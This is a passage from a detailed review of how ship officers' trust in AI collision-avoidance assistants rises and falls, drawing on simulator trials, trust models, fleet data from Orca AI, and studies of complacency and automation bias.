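Short trials can test the benefits officers hope for much better than the problems they fear. Officers can get confirmation and a clearer picture of the traffic within minutes, but they lose skill over months or years and become complacent about a tool only after using it for a while. In the Swedish trial, each person used AIM for only one or two runs, less than an hour in all. The trial also involved only three ships, too few to produce the stream of alarms that officers complain about.

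### Who took part, and in what conditions

Seven of the 19 navigators in the AIM trial were final-year students. Many of them would soon be standing watches, so their reactions are still useful for predicting how newly qualified officers will react. But students have spent little time alone on a bridge and have fewer habits for an assistant to disturb than experienced officers do. A larger problem is that only three of the 19 were working as ship's officers at the time. Four taught at Chalmers University of Technology, where the trial took place, and may have judged their colleagues' project more kindly than strangers would have.

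The participants in these studies probably also liked technology more than most seafarers do. Before trying AIM, 15 of the 19 participants felt positive or very positive about decision support, and none felt negative. In Antwerp, 60% of those who opened the survey did not finish it, and most of them left within ten minutes. If the sceptics left first, the remaining answers are too favourable, but Jirak and colleagues think the still pictures may have put people off.

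Attitudes outside such studies are more mixed. Weber and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals by the Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions. In it, 84% considered automation a threat to seafaring jobs, but more than 60% thought it could make parts of the industry safer. The questions covered autonomous ships, so the answers don't show what respondents would think of an advisory tool, but they suggest that an officer may like the tool and still distrust the company's reasons for buying it.

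Both Swedish simulator experiments took place in calm weather and good visibility. The researchers accepted running AIM without radar partly because there was no wind or current. The navigators therefore did not see how the assistant performs with rain on the radar or a strong tide, so their trust was at best calibrated for fine weather. Bad weather could lower that trust, because an assistant makes more errors in heavy rain, or raise it, because an officer who can't see out of the window needs the assistant more.

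The main limitation of the Antwerp results is that participants saw only still pictures. They had no ship to steer and couldn't watch another vessel respond to a turn. The median of 3 therefore reflects first impressions of a description, and a company would take a risk by using it to predict how its officers will behave on watch. The simulator results are a better guide to behaviour, but only for the first day.

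## How does trust rise and fall with an assistant's successes and failures?

After the first few hours with an assistant, an officer starts to learn how reliable it is. The assistant detects most ships but misses some, and some of the turns it suggests are good while others are odd. Psychologists have theories about how such a mixed record changes trust, including one that predicts trust with a simple formula. Most of the experiments used students or people who were only observing, so the results may not fully apply to an officer on watch.

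### What trust should follow

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on when people rely on machines appropriately. People misuse automation when they rely on it for something it can't do, and disuse it when they reject help it could give. For example, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Lee and See describe a loop in which information about a machine shapes a person's beliefs about it, those beliefs shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine. Whether the person actually relies on it also depends on other things, such as having enough time. The machine's next actions give the person new information, and the loop repeats. An officer who mutes an assistant breaks this loop, because even if the assistant performs well for the next month, the officer sees none of it and has no reason to change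 their mind.

Lee and See describe appropriate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Suppose an assistant detects 99% of vessels in clear weather but 60% in heavy rain, and an officer's trust drops only from 85 to 80 out of 100. That officer might look well calibrated on average but would still trust the assistant far too much in the rain. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An officer whose trust is highly specific might trust the assistant to find merchant ships but not to choose a turn.

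People can base trust on how a machine works and why it was built, as well as on its record. An officer who knows that AIM assumes other ships will hold course and speed can distrust its suggestion near a waypoint without having seen it fail there. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe two earlier accounts in which trust develops in stages, first from understanding a system well enough to predict its behaviour, then from its performance.

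Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* that Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on factors such as the risk and difficulty of the task, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. A second officer may distrust automation in general, trust this assistant after three good months, and still doubt it in thick fog. The officer's measured trust may therefore fall between a clear day and a foggy one even if the assistant has made no mistakes.

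### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, modelled learned trust as a running count. Trust is a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the model describes it with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

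trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Only *a* increases when the machine succeeds, by a fixed amount *s*, and only *b* increases when it fails, by *f*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the person's attitude before the first task. These starting values, *s* and *f* all differ between people, so Guo and Yang estimate them from each person's own trust reports and those of earlier users.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer starts with *a* = *b* = 2, a success is worth 1, and a failure is worth 5.

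| What the officer has seen | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Then 1 failure | 22 | 7 | 0.76 |
| Then 55 more successes | 77 | 7 | 0.92 |

It takes 55 successes to make up for one failure. An officer who meets ten ships a day would need five or six days.

Some of this imbalance would remain even if successes and failures had equal weight. If both weights were 1, trust at 0.92 would rise by 0.003 after another success but fall by 0.037 after a failure, because trust is already near the top of the scale. A sharp drop after a failure therefore doesn't prove that people weigh failures more heavily. Guo and Yang estimated the weights separately and found that the failure weight was larger for most people.

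If the machine's reliability *r* stays constant, trust eventually settles at *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*). With equal weights, this is simply the reliability. With a heavier weight on failures, it is lower:

| Reliability | Long-run trust if a failure counts 2.5 times as much | Long-run trust if it counts 5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
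| 80% | 0.62 | 0.44 |

An officer in the last column isn't necessarily too suspicious, because a trust rating of 0.79 doesn't mean the officer expects the assistant to work 79% of the time. Missing a fishing boat can also do far more harm than a correct detection does good, so officers have good reason to give failures more weight.

The model also predicts that each new event matters less as the record grows. After 200 successes in the example, a failure lowers trust only from 0.99 to 0.97. Such a small drop makes sense if the assistant is as reliable as before, since one failure in 201 encounters is weak evidence against it. But if salt has fouled a camera and the assistant now fails in half of all encounters, the officer's trust would take 28 more encounters, 14 of them failures, to fall to 0.75. If the officer had seen only 20 successes before the camera fouled, trust would fall below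 0.75 within four encounters.

### How well the count fits, and what it omits

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment, in which 39 people with an average age of 24 controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. A detector with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90% helped them. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and reported their trust after every one.

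The model's typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The older models normally also use other information, such as how often the person intervenes, but Guo and Yang left this out so that all three could be compared on equal terms. Their own model reached 0.072 using each person's first ten trust reports and then one more every ten trials. With a report only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. Guo and Yang did not compare it with the simplest rule, which assumes that trust has not changed since the person's last report. That rule might have done quite well, since most people's trust settled down after a while.

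Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model, "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four of the 39 almost always reported very low trust. A shipping company could not count on a good record to win over an officer who was a disbeliever. The oscillators are harder to interpret, because one of the two measures Guo and Yang used to sort people was how badly the model predicted their trust. The label may therefore cover several kinds of behaviour that the model fails to explain.

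The model's acknowledged limitations include its assumptions that the machine's ability never changes, that every task ends in either success or failure, and that the person learns the result immediately. None of these holds well for a ship's assistant. Its software changes with updates. A suggested turn can be safe but clumsy, or correct but too late to be useful. The officer also can't tell from a safe passing whether the advice was good, since the other ship may have taken all the avoiding action.

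An officer also can't count a failure they never notice. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of encounters right, but the officer notices only one failure in five and takes the others for successes. The officer then counts 99% successes, and with a failure weight of 5, trust settles at 0.95 instead of 0.79, even though the assistant performs no better.

The basic model also leaves out what officers hear from one another. *TIP* (2023) adds this to a Beta model for teams. In its model, a person adjusts their trust in a robot after comparing it with a colleague's, even if they haven't seen the robot do anything new. The model assumes that colleagues report their trust honestly and as a single number. A relieving officer is more likely to hear that the assistant has been sounding alerts for wave tops all night, and would learn a lot about false alerts from this but nothing about whether the assistant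 had missed any boats.

### Trust during a single encounter

Guo and Yang's model updates its estimate of trust only when a task ends. Song and colleagues studied how trust changes during a task. In their experiment, 26 seafarers, half with more than eight years' experience, watched a simulated autonomous bulk carrier meet a container ship coming from starboard. The bulk carrier had to give way. Participants believed they were judging an autonomous ship, but an experienced operator was steering it out of sight, following a script.

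The encounter had four versions. In the first phase, the ship turned at the usual time, either to starboard, as the COLREGs require in this situation, or to port. In the second phase, it always turned to starboard, either early or at the last moment. The ship never collided in either phase. After each run, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 for five points in it: the start, routine sailing, the choice of manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the end.

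Trust rose slightly during routine sailing, fell when the ship chose its manoeuvre, stayed low while it turned, and partly recovered by the end. The average ratings at the five points ranged only from 3.62 to 3.94, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Song and colleagues nevertheless call the fall sharp. It was statistically significant between the start and the choice of manoeuvre (p = 0.01), partly because they compared each person with themselves. They report no test showing that the early rise or the final recovery was more than chance.

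The fall in trust also can't be a simple reaction to failure, because the ship avoided a collision every time. If participants lost trust when the manoeuvre began, they may have been reacting to the danger, which would be a change in what Hoff and Bashir call situational trust. This could be useful on a real bridge, because an officer who becomes more doubtful as an encounter gets serious will probably check the assistant's advice when bad advice would be most dangerous.

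The ratings may also reflect hindsight, because participants rated all five points from memory after the run, when they already knew how the encounter had ended. The ratings differed between the four versions overall (p = 0.002), but the pattern across the five points did not differ significantly (p = 0.725). If a port turn lowered trust only from the moment the ship turned, the patterns should have differed. Participants who disliked the turn may also have marked down the calm period before it, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in the patterns. Asking for ratings during the run would have kept hindsight out of them.

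Rule compliance had the clearest effect on trust. Participants trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard than when it turned to port at the same time (p < 0.001). Both turns avoided the collision, so a model of trust based only on outcomes would count both as successes. The seafarers evidently also cared about how the ship avoided the collision, with good reason, since a port turn may work if the other ship holds her course but go badly wrong if she turns.

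Song and colleagues also fitted a model to estimate the chance of low, medium or high trust under each version. The estimated chance of low trust was 33% while the ship was turning to port at the usual time. For a starboard turn at that time, the estimated chance of high trust was 28%, the highest of any version. These percentages are not direct counts of participants.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Song and colleagues conclude that turning too early or too late reduced trust, but the only direct comparison they report a test result for is between port and starboard turns. The early and late turns also came only in the second phase, after participants had watched two runs, so familiarity or boredom could explain some of the difference.

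Differences between people mattered more than any of this. All the measured factors together, including the stage, the manoeuvre and the participants' backgrounds, accounted for 34% of the variation in the ratings. Allowing each participant their own general level of trust raised this to 77%. The extra 43 points may partly reflect dispositional trust, but they could also reflect differences in how people use a seven-point scale.

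The findings on age and experience are too weak to use. Trust fell most among participants under 30, but the youngest participant was 29, so everyone in that group was 29. Trust was higher and steadier among those over 40, yet it started lower among those with more than eight years at sea, which is strange because these groups would normally overlap. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports a similar age pattern on land. Younger adults lowered their trust more than older adults after an automated car failed (p = 0.027), although average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper suggests the older adults may have been more complacent. They may also have had more experience of machines that fail and then work again.

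Song's participants could not intervene, but an officer with an advisory assistant can reject a turn before it happens. That control might make the officer less anxious about a bad suggestion, but it might also make the officer judge it more harshly, because the officer has to answer for the result.

### Following advice that is sometimes wrong

In two other laboratory experiments, Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020, *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*) gave people imperfect aids that recommended which way to turn, and people had to decide whether to follow the advice. One aid considered only the distance between the ships, and the other also considered efficiency and the rules of the road. In both experiments people relied on the aid heavily but not completely. They were more willing to follow advice that agreed with the rules, even where this reduced the safety margin.

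Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, give more detail in two later experiments on a similar task. In the first, 72 psychology students each worked through 40 short encounters online. In 32 encounters the students had to turn left or right, and an aid called Caskade recommended the better direction in 28 of these. They knew that it could be wrong but not how often. After each encounter they received a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules.

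The students followed 72% of Caskade's correct recommendations to turn. They followed 82% of those to turn right but only 61% of those to turn left, which went against the rules they had just learned. Pharmer and colleagues treat the lower figure as a problem because a left turn was sometimes the best answer in their task. On a real ship, an officer should normally be reluctant to turn left across the bow of a vessel crossing from starboard. Officers would be right to lose trust in an aid that regularly advised such turns, even if its distances were accurate.

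In the second experiment, 56 students used a less reliable aid, which was right in 24 of 32 turns and made most of its mistakes in the harder encounters. Students followed its advice 81% of the time in easy encounters, where it was never wrong, 73% in moderate ones, and 64% in hard ones, where it was wrong about two times in five. The researchers had expected students to rely on it more when the problem was difficult. At least some of the students seem to have noticed that its advice was worse in harder encounters.

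Yet they didn't use this knowledge very well. They followed 75% of the good advice and 57% of the bad. If rejecting the advice always meant turning the other way, they chose the direction the researchers considered best in about 67% of cases. They would have reached 75% by following Caskade every time. People who can't tell good advice from bad do best to follow a mostly reliable aid every time, while those who can should reject only the bad advice. The share of advice people follow should therefore not simply match the aid's reliability, contrary to what Pharmer and colleagues suggest. A trained officer ought to be much better than a psychology student at telling good advice from bad, but nobody has run the same test with officers.

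When Caskade was wrong, students who followed its advice passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship on average, while those who rejected it passed only 21 pixels away. By that measure, following the wrong advice was unexpectedly safer than rejecting it. Either the "wrong" turns were worse only in efficiency or rule-following, or the paper's table contains a mistake. In both cases, the error trials are poor evidence of what happens when an officer follows a dangerous suggestion.

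Trust and behaviour were only loosely connected. In the first experiment, the correlation between a student's trust in Caskade and how often they followed it was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about 20% of the differences in compliance. Wickens and colleagues had found a similarly loose connection in 2020. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a review by Patton and Wickens, which combined earlier experiments and found no significant link between individuals' trust in an aid and their dependence on it. When experimenters changed the aid's reliability, trust changed more than twice as much as dependence.

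If officers start accepting more suggestions, their company can't conclude that they trust the assistant more. They may just have learned which suggestions are easy to accept. An officer can also lose a good deal of trust after the assistant fails to detect a boat, but continue to use it exactly as before because it is on the screen and everyone else uses it.

### Errors that come early and errors that come late

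In Guo and Yang's formula, a person's final trust depends only on how many successes and failures they have seen and, oddly, not on the order. The officer from the earlier example would end at 0.78 after any sequence of 95 successes and 5 failures. Their trust would drop to 0.07 before recovering if the failures all came first, and climb to 0.98 before falling if they all came last.

The interviews after the AIM trial suggested otherwise, since navigators who met an early conflict seemed to judge later ones more harshly. First impressions may affect how people interpret later events, which the formula can't represent. But the loop Lee and See describe offers a simpler explanation. An officer whose trust has fallen to 0.07 is likely to mute the assistant and then never see the 95 successes. The formula might be right about how people learn from what they see, and early errors could still do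 lasting damage to trust on a ship.

An experimenter can test this by giving three groups an aid that makes the same number of errors, placed early, late or throughout. Everyone would have to keep watching the aid. If all three groups ended with the same trust, the result would fit the formula. Lower trust in the late group would mean that recent errors count for more, while lower trust in the early group would support the idea that first impressions last. A fourth group, free to switch the aid off, would show whether early errors matter mainly because people stop watching it.

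In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez (2006) criticized earlier work for concentrating on how often automation fails and almost completely ignoring when the failures occur. For *Understanding reliance on automation* (2014), Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues had 60 younger and 60 older adults operate a simulated combine harvester with an imperfect obstacle detector. The task resembles working with a lookout assistant, because the operator has other work to do while a machine watches for obstacles. But a harvester driver can usually see an obstacle that the detector missed. An officer at night may never see a boat that the assistant missed, so a miss late in the assistant's use may have no effect on the officer's trust.

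For a company, the order of errors matters most during familiarisation, when officers' first impressions depend on the waters they happen to start in. The company could show them a few typical failures alongside typical successes in a simulator, so that they already expect the first bad suggestion on watch.

### From one encounter to a career

Song's experiment covers a few minutes and Guo and Yang's data cover an hour, while an officer's career spans thousands of encounters over decades. Joining these timescales means assuming that officers start each encounter with the trust they had at the end of the last one, which may not be true.

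This doesn't fit Song's results, in which trust had not fully returned to its starting level by the end of the encounter. If officers lost just a tenth of a point each time and carried the loss forward, trust that started at 3.9 would reach the bottom of the seven-point scale after 29 encounters, or about three days on a busy route. Officers don't generally lose all trust that quickly, so most of the dip must disappear between encounters or never have been a lasting change. The dip may reflect how an officer feels while a ship is turning, but it is weak evidence of how that officer will regard the assistant next year.

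The Beta model is a better candidate because it adds up experience over time, but it gives a failure three years ago the same weight as one this morning. Guo and Yang's participants had one five-minute break, so we can't learn from their data how trust changes when an officer goes home for three months and returns to a different ship.

If officers gradually forget old events, the model predicts that a failure after many successes will lower their trust much more. Without forgetting, an officer in the example who has seen 1,000 successes loses only 0.005 of trust after a failure. If the officer's *a* and *b* instead both shrink by 2% before each new encounter, then after a long run of successes *a* levels off at 50 and *b* falls almost to zero. A failure then lowers trust from nearly 1 to 0.91, however long that run was. Only a study that follows the same officers for months could show which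 version is more realistic.

An assistant may not stay the same long enough for an officer to build up a record of its successes and failures. Over a career, an officer will use products from several makers, and each may change with every update. The officer then has to judge how much of the old record still applies. An officer who has seen one assistant miss wooden boats has good reason to expect the next one to miss them too, since small unlit boats are hard for every sensor to detect. The old assistant's skill at suggesting turns is a weaker guide to the new one's, because it depends on software that may have little in common with the new software.

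## What do months of use at sea show?

Makers have data from ships that have carried their assistants for about a year, far longer than the trust experiments lasted. In 2026 Orca AI, whose cameras Lloyd's Register had evaluated, published an analysis with the insurer NorthStandard in which close encounters fell by about half. How much of that drop the assistant caused is much less clear.

### Half as many close encounters

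NorthStandard is a P&I club, a mutual insurer that covers shipowners' liability to third parties. The main figures come from *Study From Orca AI, NorthStandard Highlights Role of AI on Navigational Safety* (2026), an article in the trade publication Marine Link that reads like a press release. The study covered 139 vessels and more than 10.8 million nautical miles, or about 78,000 miles per ship. Sailing that distance at 13 knots takes about 250 days, so the data represent roughly a year of ordinary trading per ship.

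The researchers counted "high-severity close encounters", which they defined by CPA, TCPA, the COLREGs situation and traffic density. Marine Link doesn't report the limits they used or the number of encounters.

| Where and when | Fall in high-severity close encounters |
|---|---|
| All waters, within six months | 22% |
| All waters, over twelve months | 52% |
| North and Baltic Seas | 36% |
| China Sea and Japan Sea | 18% |

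Close encounters fell by 52% between the first three months after installation and months 10 to 12, for example from 100 to 48. More than half of the fall seems to have come after the sixth month. This is surprising, because people learning a new screen usually improve fastest at the start. Officers may need many months to learn to use the assistant well, but something else may also have changed during the year.

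### What else could explain the fall

The first three months are an unreliable baseline because crews are still sorting out new alerts, which could distract them and cause more close encounters than usual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet had 100 close encounters a quarter before installation, 140 while its crews were learning the system, and 67 at the end of the year. The number would have fallen 52% from the baseline but only 33% from the level before installation. The baseline could also understate the improvement. If the assistant helped from the first day and cut the number from 100 to 80 in the first quarter, a further fall of 52% would leave 38, which is 62% below the level before installation. Without data from before installation, nobody can tell whether the fall from the baseline overstates or understates the improvement.

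The two periods also fall in different seasons on any one ship. China, for example, bans most fishing in its coastal seas for much of the summer. A ship that trades there and gets the system in September spends the first three months among fishing fleets and the last three, from June to August, mostly without them. These seasonal differences would largely cancel out if the companies installed the system evenly through the year, but Marine Link does not give the installation dates.

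Routes could have an even larger effect. Suppose ships have 10 close encounters per 10,000 miles in busy waters and 1 in the open ocean, and neither rate ever changes. If the ships sail half their miles in busy waters at first but only a fifth at the end, the overall rate falls by 49%, from 5.5 to 2.8, even though no officer has done anything differently. The regional figures give some reason to suspect a change in routes, since both are well below 52%. Either the improvement elsewhere was larger than 52%, or the ships moved towards waters where close encounters are rarer. The rate in each region and the miles sailed there would show which.

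The officers on each ship also changed during the study. Contracts at sea usually last a few months, so many of the officers on watch in months 10 to 12 had probably not been on board when the system was installed. A ship's performance can improve because its officers learn to use the assistant or because their replacements are better navigators. The study tracked ships rather than individual officers, so it can't test the models of trust, which depend on what one person has seen.

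Managers ashore may have coached captains from the recordings, as Seaspan's did. This could explain why so much of the fall came late, when managers had more recordings to discuss. Officers may also sail more carefully because they know someone can replay their watch. For *Technology introduction on ships*, Bhardwaj, Bhattacharya and colleagues interviewed managers and senior officers and surveyed officers by questionnaire. They concluded that new technology improves safety at sea but also brings more work and more surveillance.

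Marine Link reports that ships also followed their safety management systems more closely in open waters. Managers reviewing the recordings could explain this, but so could an assistant that reminds officers of the company's passing distance. The improvement was similar on old and new ships. Marine Link presents this as evidence that the assistant helps regardless of the bridge's other equipment, but coaching and recording would also affect both old and new ships.

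The way encounters are counted may have changed over time. If the encounters come from the platform's own recordings, a software update that removes false detections will lower the count without making any ship safer.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

A company that buys an assistant for its whole fleet can't install it everywhere at once, so it could draw lots for which ships use it first. Technicians would fit the sensors and recorder on every ship at the start, but leave the officers' screen off on the ships still waiting. The company could then count close encounters in the same way and in the same months on all of them. It could also draw lots for which captains get coaching:

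| | No coaching from shore | Coaching from shore |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen off** | Recording only | Recording and coaching |
| **Screen on** | Recording and assistant | Recording, assistant and coaching |

Suppose that, without coaching, close encounters fall from 100 to 70 on ships with the screen off and from 100 to 48 on ships with it on. The first fall must come from the season, the traffic, the recording or something else that affected both groups. The assistant's effect is the further fall from 70 to 48, a reduction of 31%. Because every ship has a recorder, this design can't measure the effect of recording, but that effect doesn't distort the comparison. An owner may object to withholding a safety device, but the ships due to receive it last would have to wait anyway.

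After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute developed the Shipboard Piloting Expert System for Exxon's tankers. It warned of collision danger and recommended courses and times to turn. Grabowski and Sanborn (2003), in *Human performance and embedded intelligent technology in safety-critical systems*, tested it on one ship, the Exxon Benicia, during 16 voyages over two years. They switched it on for some voyages and off for others, and the captain told the crew whether it was on.

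Researchers divided the passages through Prince William Sound into 247 legs and graded each as low, medium or high stress by conditions such as visibility, traffic, wind and ice. Officers touched the navigation screen more often with the assistant on, but only on medium- and high-stress legs. Yet on those legs the ship strayed further from its planned track with the assistant than without it (p = 0.09 for medium stress and 0.05 for high). The assistant helped mainly on low-stress legs, where officers needed it least.

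However, Grabowski and Sanborn counted a smaller CPA as better, because earlier studies had equated safe navigation with keeping close to the planned track. Orca AI and NorthStandard presumably counted a small CPA as a sign of danger. In the 2003 results, the Exxon Benicia passed closer to other vessels in low stress when the assistant was on (p = 0.03), which Grabowski and Sanborn call an improvement but which is worse by the other standard. In high stress it passed further away, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.14). A ship that gives others more room also leaves its planned track, so some of the larger track errors may have come from safer passing.

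Only 39 legs were high-stress, which Grabowski and Sanborn acknowledge is too few for firm conclusions. The same people often served for a whole voyage, so the 247 legs were not independent.

### Why heavy use does not show trust

According to Marine Link, crews used Orca AI's platform more in congested waters, a sign that it has become part of bridge work. But some of this difference would arise regardless of what officers thought of the assistant, because more ships nearby mean more alerts to acknowledge and more targets to select.

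Heavy use can also mean that officers are struggling to find what they need. Grabowski and Sanborn could not tell whether this explained the extra touches on the Exxon Benicia or whether the officers were getting help. One master found the assistant helpful "when he had time to absorb all of its information", but less so when he needed critical information quickly. In questionnaires, masters, mates and pilots mostly reported more confidence in the ship's ordinary navigation system than in the assistant, although the differences were not statistically significant. The study did not measure trust, but its results suggest that officers may use an assistant heavily without much confidence in it.

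A fall in close encounters doesn't measure trust either, or show whether officers still check for themselves. Suppose one officer gets an alert about a crossing ship, takes two bearings, looks at the ship's lights and then turns. Another officer, on a different ship, reads the same alert and turns at once. If both officers' ships pass a mile and a half clear, their recorded tracks may look the same. The difference would show only when the assistant was wrong or gave no alert.

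The platform also can't record a close encounter with a boat it has missed, so the number of recorded encounters could fall even if the crew had stopped looking out of the window. To find out whether officers make their own checks, researchers have to observe them, for example by recording when officers take bearings or select a radar target before any alert.

### How officers got used to AIS

Researchers have studied change over time more closely for AIS, which became compulsory on most merchant ships on international voyages in December 2004. Grabowski and Dhami (2005), in *Early Adoption Technology Performance Impact*, compared the work of masters, mates and shore-based traffic operators before and after AIS came to the St Lawrence Seaway in 2003. Unlike the Orca AI study, theirs included a period without the tool. They found that AIS improved the monitoring of voyage plans and helped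 with vigilance and decisions. They recommended a second evaluation once use had settled, with a wider range of participants, including less experienced ones.

Dhami and Grabowski's later paper, *Technology impacts on safety and decision making over time in marine transportation* (2011), used AIS to examine how a technology's influence on its users' decision performance and decision processes changes over time. Researchers need to measure both repeatedly, because performance can improve while the process gets worse. For example, an officer might pass other ships at safer distances each month while comparing fewer sources of information.

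Dhami and Grabowski also studied users' perceptions of the technology, including its usefulness and ease of use. These differ from trust, since an officer may find AIS useful for learning a ship's name and still doubt the position it gives. AIS also supplies information without recommending a manoeuvre, so studying it can't show how officers come to treat advice.

For *Training and Technology Onboard Ship*, Bailey, Ellis and Sampson (2008) repeated the same week of observations at Dover Coastguard in October 2004, 2005 and 2007. Coastguard staff compared each ship's AIS data with what its officer reported by radio, while two researchers took turns listening to calls between ships.

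| Measure | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships sending wrong AIS data | 10.4% | 7.9% | 3.5% |
| Radio calls between ships, per 100 ship movements | 12.5 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Share of calls about avoiding collision, where the purpose was clear | 89.4% | 92.0% | 94.2% |

Officers got better at keeping their AIS data correct, though probably by less than the first row suggests. By 2007 the coastguard staff observing them had also got used to AIS and were less interested in small errors. The staff had begun reading out the draught shown on AIS and asking the officer to confirm it, so an officer could simply agree.

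The wording of the radio calls suggests that trust was growing. In 2004 officers asked other ships where they were going, although AIS already displayed it. In 2005 one officer said that AIS showed the other ship bound for Antwerp and asked whether this was correct. By 2007 officers rarely asked, and some used the destination on the screen to plan a manoeuvre. The data had become more accurate over the same period, so officers may have been right to trust it more, but errors in the destination were still the most common kind in 2007. Bailey and colleagues quote examples of these calls but do not count each kind, and they did not follow the same officers from year to year.

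Officers also came to use AIS in ways nobody had planned. It gave them the names of nearby ships, which made it easy to call another bridge and agree on a manoeuvre. In 2006 the Maritime and Coastguard Agency repeated its general advice against using radio to avoid collisions, but the calls became more frequent. Officers had also begun sending text messages over AIS. Over ten weeks, the coastguard recorded 2,357 messages from ships and shore stations, including tests, greetings, insults and a few proposals for how to pass.

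By 2007 almost every caller addressed the other ship by name. Among the few who gave its position instead, the share who got an answer fell from 70% in 2004 to 50% in 2007. The later figure comes from only about eight calls, so the fall may be due to chance. Bailey and colleagues suggest that officers had come to expect their ship's name and no longer listened as closely for its position. If they are right, the people most at risk are on yachts and fishing boats without AIS, who usually can't read a ship's name at night.

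## Does a good record lead officers to check less and lose skill?

If an assistant has been right for months, an officer has less reason to check its output and less need to work out each manoeuvre alone. In laboratory experiments, some people accept a reliable aid's first wrong answer without checking it properly, and others accept it even after checking. The evidence that a longer run of successes makes people more careless is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence on whether officers lose the skill of judging traffic.

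### Why checking fades

Suppose an officer meets ten ships a day and spends half a minute checking the assistant's assessment of each, for instance by taking a second bearing. If the assistant is wrong about one ship in 1,000, the officer will find an error about once every 100 days, after more than eight hours of checking. Many of those errors would have done no harm. Avoiding a collision is well worth five minutes a day, but the officer almost never sees any benefit from the checks and also has to fill in the log and answer the radio.

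The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate jobs because they consider people unreliable, but leave operators the parts they can't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. Operators also have to watch the machine, although research had shown that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. When the machine fails, they have to take over using skills they have largely stopped practising. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

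Suppose a ship's officer has to manoeuvre for another ship once a day, or 180 times in a six-month contract, and the assistant handles 98% of these encounters well. An officer who simply accepts its suggestions still has to solve about four difficult encounters, but gets no practice from the other 176. With an advisory tool, though, the officer can keep practising by working out each manoeuvre before looking at the suggestion.

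In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency and most automation bias in terms of attention. They found that both experts and beginners become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias can lead an officer to overlook a ship because the assistant gave no alert (an omission error) or to make a wrong turn because the assistant suggested it (a commission error). In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated aid well when that was their only task, but when they had several tasks, they missed far more failures if the aid's reliability stayed constant than if it varied.

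### The first wrong answer

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured what people check before they accept an aid's answer. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm signalled a fault, the students had to identify the cause and order the right repair while doing two smaller tasks. One group of 14 worked without an aid, and three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed the fault. For one of these three groups, the aid also recommended what to do, and for another, it carried out the necessary steps once the student accepted its diagnosis.

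Students could verify a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, so the researchers had a record of what each student looked at. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong and to check it. Over about two hours, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses, then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

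While the aid was reliable, the students who had one still opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed, and cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading necessary to see that it was wrong. The students who accepted it spent no longer on each reading than before, whereas those who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". An officer might likewise glance at the radar because the procedure requires it, without noticing that the picture contradicts the assistant.

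Manzey and colleagues then tested whether the aid's record mattered. Another 88 students used the version that carried out the repairs. It gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end of the session. For half the students, it had also given a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The table shows how many accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end:

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
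|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The longer run of successes made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 successes than after 5. Seeing an earlier failure seems to have mattered more. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The paper reports this difference as significant (p < 0.03), but with only 11 errors, a stricter exact test gives a borderline p-value of about 0.05. An earlier study by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey found a similar effect, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

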